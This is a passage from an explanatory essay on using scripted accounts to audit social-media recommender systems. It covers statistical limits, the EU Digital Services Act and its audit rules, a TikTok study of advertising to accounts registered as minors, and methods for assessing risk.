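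The last step is to compare the results with what real users saw. The auditor needs donors whose data played no part in building the histories, for the same reason that engineers test a model on data it was not trained on. The auditor matches 200 donors aged about 20 with 200 aged about 40 who have similar viewing habits. The younger donors saw 4.1 points more dieting videos (95% interval 1.9 to 6.3) and 0.4 points more trading tips (−1.5 to 2.3), which agrees with the results from the replayed histories.

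Agreement between the donors and the accounts isn't proof, because nobody can assign ages to donors, and the matched groups may differ in ways their data don't show. If the donors had shown no gap in dieting videos, the auditor would have had to look for a difference between them and the accounts. For example, the platform might treat suspected bots differently, or age might matter less after several years of use. If the donors are reasonably representative, their data can also support a claim about how common dieting videos are, while the paired accounts provide the evidence that stated age is a cause.

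The plan requires 900 accounts, slightly more than Morosini and colleagues ran on X. An auditor with fewer should start with the twins, the original script and the fully recorded histories. The intermediate stages mainly help locate where a finding stops holding. They are less informative about people, since a history that is half script and half human may resemble nobody's. As with the convex-hull check, a point between two known cases can still be unlike the model's training data.

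With 18 results in the table, about one would fall outside its margin by chance even if stated age had no effect. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which row to base the conclusion on, which here is the last one.

### Behaviour that nobody tested

A finding can be stable across every tested script and still be wrong for most users. Suppose an auditor varies the number of followed accounts from 0 to 60 and always finds a gap of about 9 points. If the platform stops using stated age once an account follows 100 others, the gap is zero beyond that point. Most of the Twitter users recorded by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti followed more than 100 accounts, so on such a platform the stable result would apply only to a minority. Adding more scripts between 0 and 60 would make the result look more secure without testing the range where most users fall.

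Scripts that seem varied may also share a feature the auditor never thought to change. Ten scripts with ten different interests are a poor test if all of them run for six hours without a break. Every script in a test may also encounter the same copy of the platform's model, which limits the test if that model is underspecified.

Changing one feature at a time leaves most combinations untested. Ten features with two settings each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible scripts, and the auditor tests only 11 of them, the original and one change for each feature. If the platform responds to stated age only when an account neither searches nor follows anyone, adding either action removes the effect, and the auditor will notice. But if an effect appears only when an account does both, none of the 11 scripts will trigger it. Recorded histories help because they contain the combinations that occur in real life,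 but they cover only the people who donated them. With 50 donors, the chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of users is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

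## Scripted tests as evidence under the law

A scripted test can show that a platform broke the law even if it provides little information about most users, depending on what the law requires. The main European law on large platforms is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. It contains bans, duties to inform users and broader duties to manage risks, and showing a breach of each requires a different kind of claim.

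| Legal question | Claim needed | What scripted accounts can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Did the platform give a false explanation or leave an advertisement unlabelled? | Existence | One properly recorded account can be enough |
| Did the platform use a minor's profile to choose advertisements? | Response | Matched accounts can show this for the histories tested |
| How probable is a risk to users? | Prevalence | A risk to look for, but no estimate without data on users |
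| Did a safety measure reduce the risk? | Response on two dates, then prevalence | Whether the recommender now treats the same script differently |

Scripted accounts can show that TikTok's explanations of its recommendations are false, whether or not the accounts behave like people. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok labelled 34% of the videos it showed them with the explanation "You commented on similar videos", which was false for these accounts.

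Other bans concern the reason for a recommendation, so a single example doesn't prove a breach. Article 28(2) of the DSA bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. A girl who likes make-up and sees a lipstick advertisement may be seeing an advertisement that everybody sees. To show profiling, an auditor has to change the account's interests, hold the rest fixed and check whether the advertisements change. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. If two accounts with very different histories switch to that version, their feeds should differ no more than those of twin accounts.

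For other duties, even a clear example of harm may not prove a breach. Lawyers distinguish obligations of result, which a company breaches if the result doesn't occur, from obligations of means, which require only suitable efforts. Under Article 28(1), platforms must take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors. One disturbing video in a scripted account's feed doesn't show that the measures were inadequate, because no proportionate measure would stop every such video. The video may still justify an investigation, which requires less evidence than a fine. Eight US state attorneys general opened an investigation after the Journal's tests of TikTok.

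### Risk assessments, audits and access to data

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to minors, public health and democratic debate. The assessment must take into account the risks' "severity and probability" (quoted in Meßmer and Degeling, 2023, *Auditing Recommender Systems*). Article 35 requires platforms to take measures to reduce these risks, and Article 37 requires them to hire an independent organisation to audit their compliance every year. Article 40 allows researchers vetted by the authorities to obtain internal data to study systemic risks.

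A scripted test can help with the first step of a risk assessment, identifying risks. If a company's assessment doesn't mention that its recommender can fill a feed with videos about depression, one account like kentucky_96 shows that the assessment has left out a risk. The next step is to estimate how probable the risk is, which requires knowing how many users get such feeds.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the hired auditors to reach a conclusion on each of the platform's legal obligations with high but not absolute confidence. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on those obligations negative. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, platforms must publish the audit report three months after the audit ends, and the authorities can use it in their supervision.

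The regulation defines a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems", which is broad enough to include scripted accounts. Its introductory recitals state that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, for example on the live platform "through data scraping or adversarial testing". Under the binding articles, however, auditors must always test a company's internal controls but must test compliance itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. An outside researcher's scripted audit could presumably give them such doubts.

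Article 12 of the regulation requires auditors to choose samples "in a way that ensures representativeness of the data or information" and to justify the sample size and sampling method. Where appropriate, they must consider changes to the service during the year, personalisation, and groups such as minors. A recital suggests sampling separately from the groups of users that personalisation creates, or stating the margin of error and explaining why it is acceptable.

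An invented example shows why separate sampling helps. Suppose that 0.2% of a platform's users get feeds dominated by videos about self-harm, and that an auditor can afford to have people review 1,000 feeds. A simple random sample would contain about two such feeds, giving an estimate of about 0.2% with a margin of error of about 0.28 percentage points. The auditor would also have a 14% chance of finding none.

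Now suppose that all the affected users belong to the 2% who often watch videos about mental health. One in ten users in this group is then affected. If the auditor draws all 1,000 feeds from it, the estimate is

within the group: 10% ± 1.9 points

among all users: 0.02 × 10% = 0.2% ± 0.04 points

The second estimate is about seven times as precise, but it leaves out anyone affected outside the group. The auditor should therefore keep part of the sample for people outside that group.

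Scripted accounts are not a sample of users, so an auditor could treat the test as an experiment and avoid the rule on samples. The auditor would still need representative data before applying the result to the platform's users.

### Adding behavioural tests to official audits

Solarova and colleagues examined how auditors checked compliance with three sets of rules in the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The rules covered recommender transparency, profiling minors and advertising that uses sensitive data. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard whose methods come from financial auditing. Under this standard, auditors inspect documents, watch staff carry out procedures, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation, and repeat some procedures themselves.

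These methods suit auditing a company's finances because a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. But a recommender can behave differently after an update, or for a user with a different history, even if the paperwork is in order. Solarova and colleagues found that the auditors' methods were inconsistent and often lacked technical depth, and propose adding behavioural tests, in which auditors simulate users and analyse what the platform recommends to them.

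Scripted tests would be more informative when run by the platform's auditors than by outsiders, because the platform must give its auditors access to all necessary data, including personal data. An auditor could run matched accounts and then check the platform's records for users with similar histories. In the test plan described earlier, the outside auditor had to rely on volunteers for data on real users.

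The main risk is that auditors paid by the platform might choose mild scripts, such as ones that watch only cooking videos. As a partial safeguard, the audit report must describe the tests planned in advance and any later changes, so readers can judge how demanding the tests were. The European Commission also recognises in its rules that a company's test environment may contain errors or omissions, which is a reason to run some tests on the live platform.

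### Advertising to minors on TikTok

*The DSA's Blind Spot*, by several of the same researchers, describes an example of the kind of test they want official audits to include. In December 2025 they ran four pairs of accounts that appeared to be in Germany. In each pair, one account's stated age was 16 or 17 and the other's was 20 or 21, and both had the same gender and interest. The only signal of age was the date of birth given at registration.

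For one day, the accounts searched for videos on their topic. A language model used each video's description to classify whether it matched the topic, and the account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. Over the next ten days, the accounts spent an hour a day on the For You feed, treating matching videos the same way and skipping the rest. The researchers dropped the politics pair because its videos were too hard to classify.

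The remaining six accounts saw 7,095 videos, and a second model classified 1,346 of them as commercial. These were either formal advertisements, which TikTok is paid to show, or other commercial posts, such as an influencer's paid recommendation of a face cream. Only 14 of the 237 posts of this second kind shown to the minors' accounts carried the label that TikTok requires. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model about the type of advertising in about 90% of cases.

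The table shows how many of the advertisements matched the account's interest. The baseline is how many advertisements on the same topic were shown to accounts in the same age group with other interests.

| Account | Formal advertisements | Baseline | Other commercial posts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 1 of 21 | 2 of 7 | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 |
| Beauty, age 21 | 2 of 6 | 86 of 509 | 154 of 240 | 12 of 326 |
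| Fitness, age 17 | 0 of 0 | 1 of 28 | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 |
| Fitness, age 20 | 58 of 301 | 19 of 214 | 214 of 233 | 82 of 333 |
| Gaming, age 16 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 21 | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 |
| Gaming, age 21 | 49 of 208 | 28 of 307 | 82 of 93 | 4 of 473 |

For other commercial posts, the minors' rates were 84 to 93 percentage points above the baseline. The audit had only one account of each kind, but drift between identical accounts is very unlikely to produce gaps this large. This is strong evidence that TikTok personalised commercial posts for accounts registered to minors, much as it did for adults.

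The audit doesn't show a breach of Article 28(2) of the DSA, which bans advertising to minors based on profiling, because the DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". If a brand pays the influencer and not TikTok, the ban doesn't apply. The researchers recommend defining advertising by its commercial purpose, extending the ban to match, and making platforms detect and label undisclosed advertising.

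The study also concludes that TikTok complies with the ban as it stands, but the evidence for this is weak. The three minors' accounts saw only 28 formal advertisements between them, and the fitness account saw none. If TikTok had targeted the 16-year-old gamer as it targeted the adult one, an average of 1.6 of the account's seven advertisements would have been about games, compared with 0.6 without targeting, and a difference that small can't be reliably detected. The account saw three, which is significantly above the baseline in the researchers' test (p just under 0.05). However, that test is unreliable for such small numbers, and Fisher's exact test, which suits them better, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the result neither establishes a breach nor rules one out.

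A regulator also shouldn't conclude that about nine in ten of the commercial posts German teenagers see match their interests. The scripted accounts liked and bookmarked every matching video they found, which few teenagers do. The researchers' argument about the gap in the law requires only that TikTok can show minors personalised commercial posts, but how urgently lawmakers should close the gap depends partly on how many of these posts real minors see.

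TikTok's rules forbid automated accounts. The study argues that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits breaking such rules in research on systemic risks. That provision gives researchers access to a platform's publicly accessible data, but whether this includes a personalised feed visible only to a fictitious teenager's account is open to interpretation.

### Turning a risk into something to test

"Harm to mental health" is too broad for any of these methods to test. Meßmer and Degeling, writing for a German think tank now called interface, propose dividing such risks into scenarios. A scenario specifies the people affected and their characteristics, the harm they suffer, how the platform contributes to it, and the wider effect on society. Their process has four steps: study the platform and bring together the people the audit should involve, define and prioritise scenarios, choose and carry out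 measurements, and evaluate the results.

In one example derived from the Journal's test of TikTok, a user in their early twenties is in a personal crisis, the For You recommender shows them too many videos about self-harm, and this worsens a mental health crisis among young adults. Scripted accounts can test only the recommender's part in this. Researchers need surveys or viewing records to find out how many young adults in a crisis use TikTok and what they watch, and clinical or experimental studies to find out how the videos affect them.

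Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into high and normal priority, based on how many people they affect, whether the harm can be reversed or remedied, and whether the platform already has countermeasures. They oppose multiplying probability by severity because they think the probability of such harms can't be determined objectively. That objection is reasonable for harms like lower self-esteem, but less so for exposure. TikTok can count how many users saw 50 videos about self-harm in a week, even if nobody can say how many of those users became more depressed because of them.

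They also predicted that auditors would mostly check whether a company had conducted and documented a risk assessment, not whether the assessment was valid. The regulation adopted later requires auditors to examine whether the company analysed each risk appropriately, including how it considered probability and severity. An auditor would have good reason to object if a company had relied on scripted accounts alone to call a risk improbable.

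### How a report for Ofcom rates the methods

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, commissioned a comparison of methods for finding out whether a recommender exposes people to illegal or harmful content. In *Evaluating recommender systems*, Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) scored the methods from 1 to 10 on several criteria, drawing on the literature and expert interviews. The last column of the table shows whether researchers could use each method without the platform's help.

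| Method | Insight | Validity | Usable by outsiders alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on the platform's own users | 9.0 | 9.0 | No |
| Tracing a harmful recommendation back through the system | 9.5 | 8.5 | No |
| Causal analysis of existing records | 8.0 | 7.5 | Only if they have the records |
| Experiment outside the platform, such as with a browser extension | 5.0 | 6.5 | Yes |
| User surveys | 6.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
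| Scripted accounts | 5.0 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Simulation of the whole platform | 4.0 | 3.0 | No |

The scores are the research team's judgements, and the report warns against reading much into exact values. The validity score also combines external validity with internal validity, which is whether a study correctly measures an effect on the accounts it tested. Audits with scripted accounts can have high internal validity but low external validity, so a regulator who needs a response claim could wrongly dismiss such an audit because of its validity score of 3.5.

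Howard and colleagues write that scripted accounts are most useful for studying a user's first 10 to 20 interactions and become less valid the longer they run. They attribute this claim to a workshop with three participants, so the exact range is weakly supported. The reasoning is sound for scripts that follow an invented rule, but it applies less to accounts that replay a real person's history.

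The three methods with the highest validity all require the platform's cooperation or its records. Outsiders may therefore use scripted accounts more because they lack access than because they prefer the method.

### The platforms' objection and the data that could answer it

A platform can base a serious objection on these same rules. The DSA concerns risks to people, and no people used the scripted accounts. Critics can try as many scripts as they like and publish the one with the most alarming feed. If the auditors a platform hires must use representative samples and justify them, a regulator shouldn't accept weaker evidence from anyone else. Penalties based on scripted tests could also lead companies to adjust their recommenders to pass the tests rather than to protect users. For example, a company could suppress every video that mentions depression, including those that help people live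 with it. Meßmer and Degeling also warn about such overblocking.

This objection, like TikTok's reply to the Journal, is strong against prevalence claims but does not weaken existence claims. To rebut a response claim, the company would have to explain why the recommender would respond differently to real users.

The company is also best placed to find out how common such feeds are. If it says a scripted feed is unrepresentative, a regulator can ask how many users had a feed like it. The researchers would specify what counts as similar, say at least 100 videos about self-harm among 200 consecutive recommendations. The company would search its records, and an auditor or vetted researchers would check the search and review a sample of the feeds.

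The answer might support the company. If the company found three such users among ten million, the scripted result would describe a very rare event. If it found 0.2%, as in the example above, the feed would still be unusual, but 20,000 people would have received one. The company would be right that the script was unrepresentative, but the risk could still be serious, since the DSA requires the company to consider severity as well as probability.

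A refusal to provide the figure wouldn't prove that the scripted result was typical. The company might have deleted old records for privacy reasons or never labelled videos by topic. Its records would also misclassify teenagers who registered as adults. To learn what those teenagers see, researchers would need viewing histories from young people whose real ages they know, collected with consent from the participants and, where necessary, their parents.
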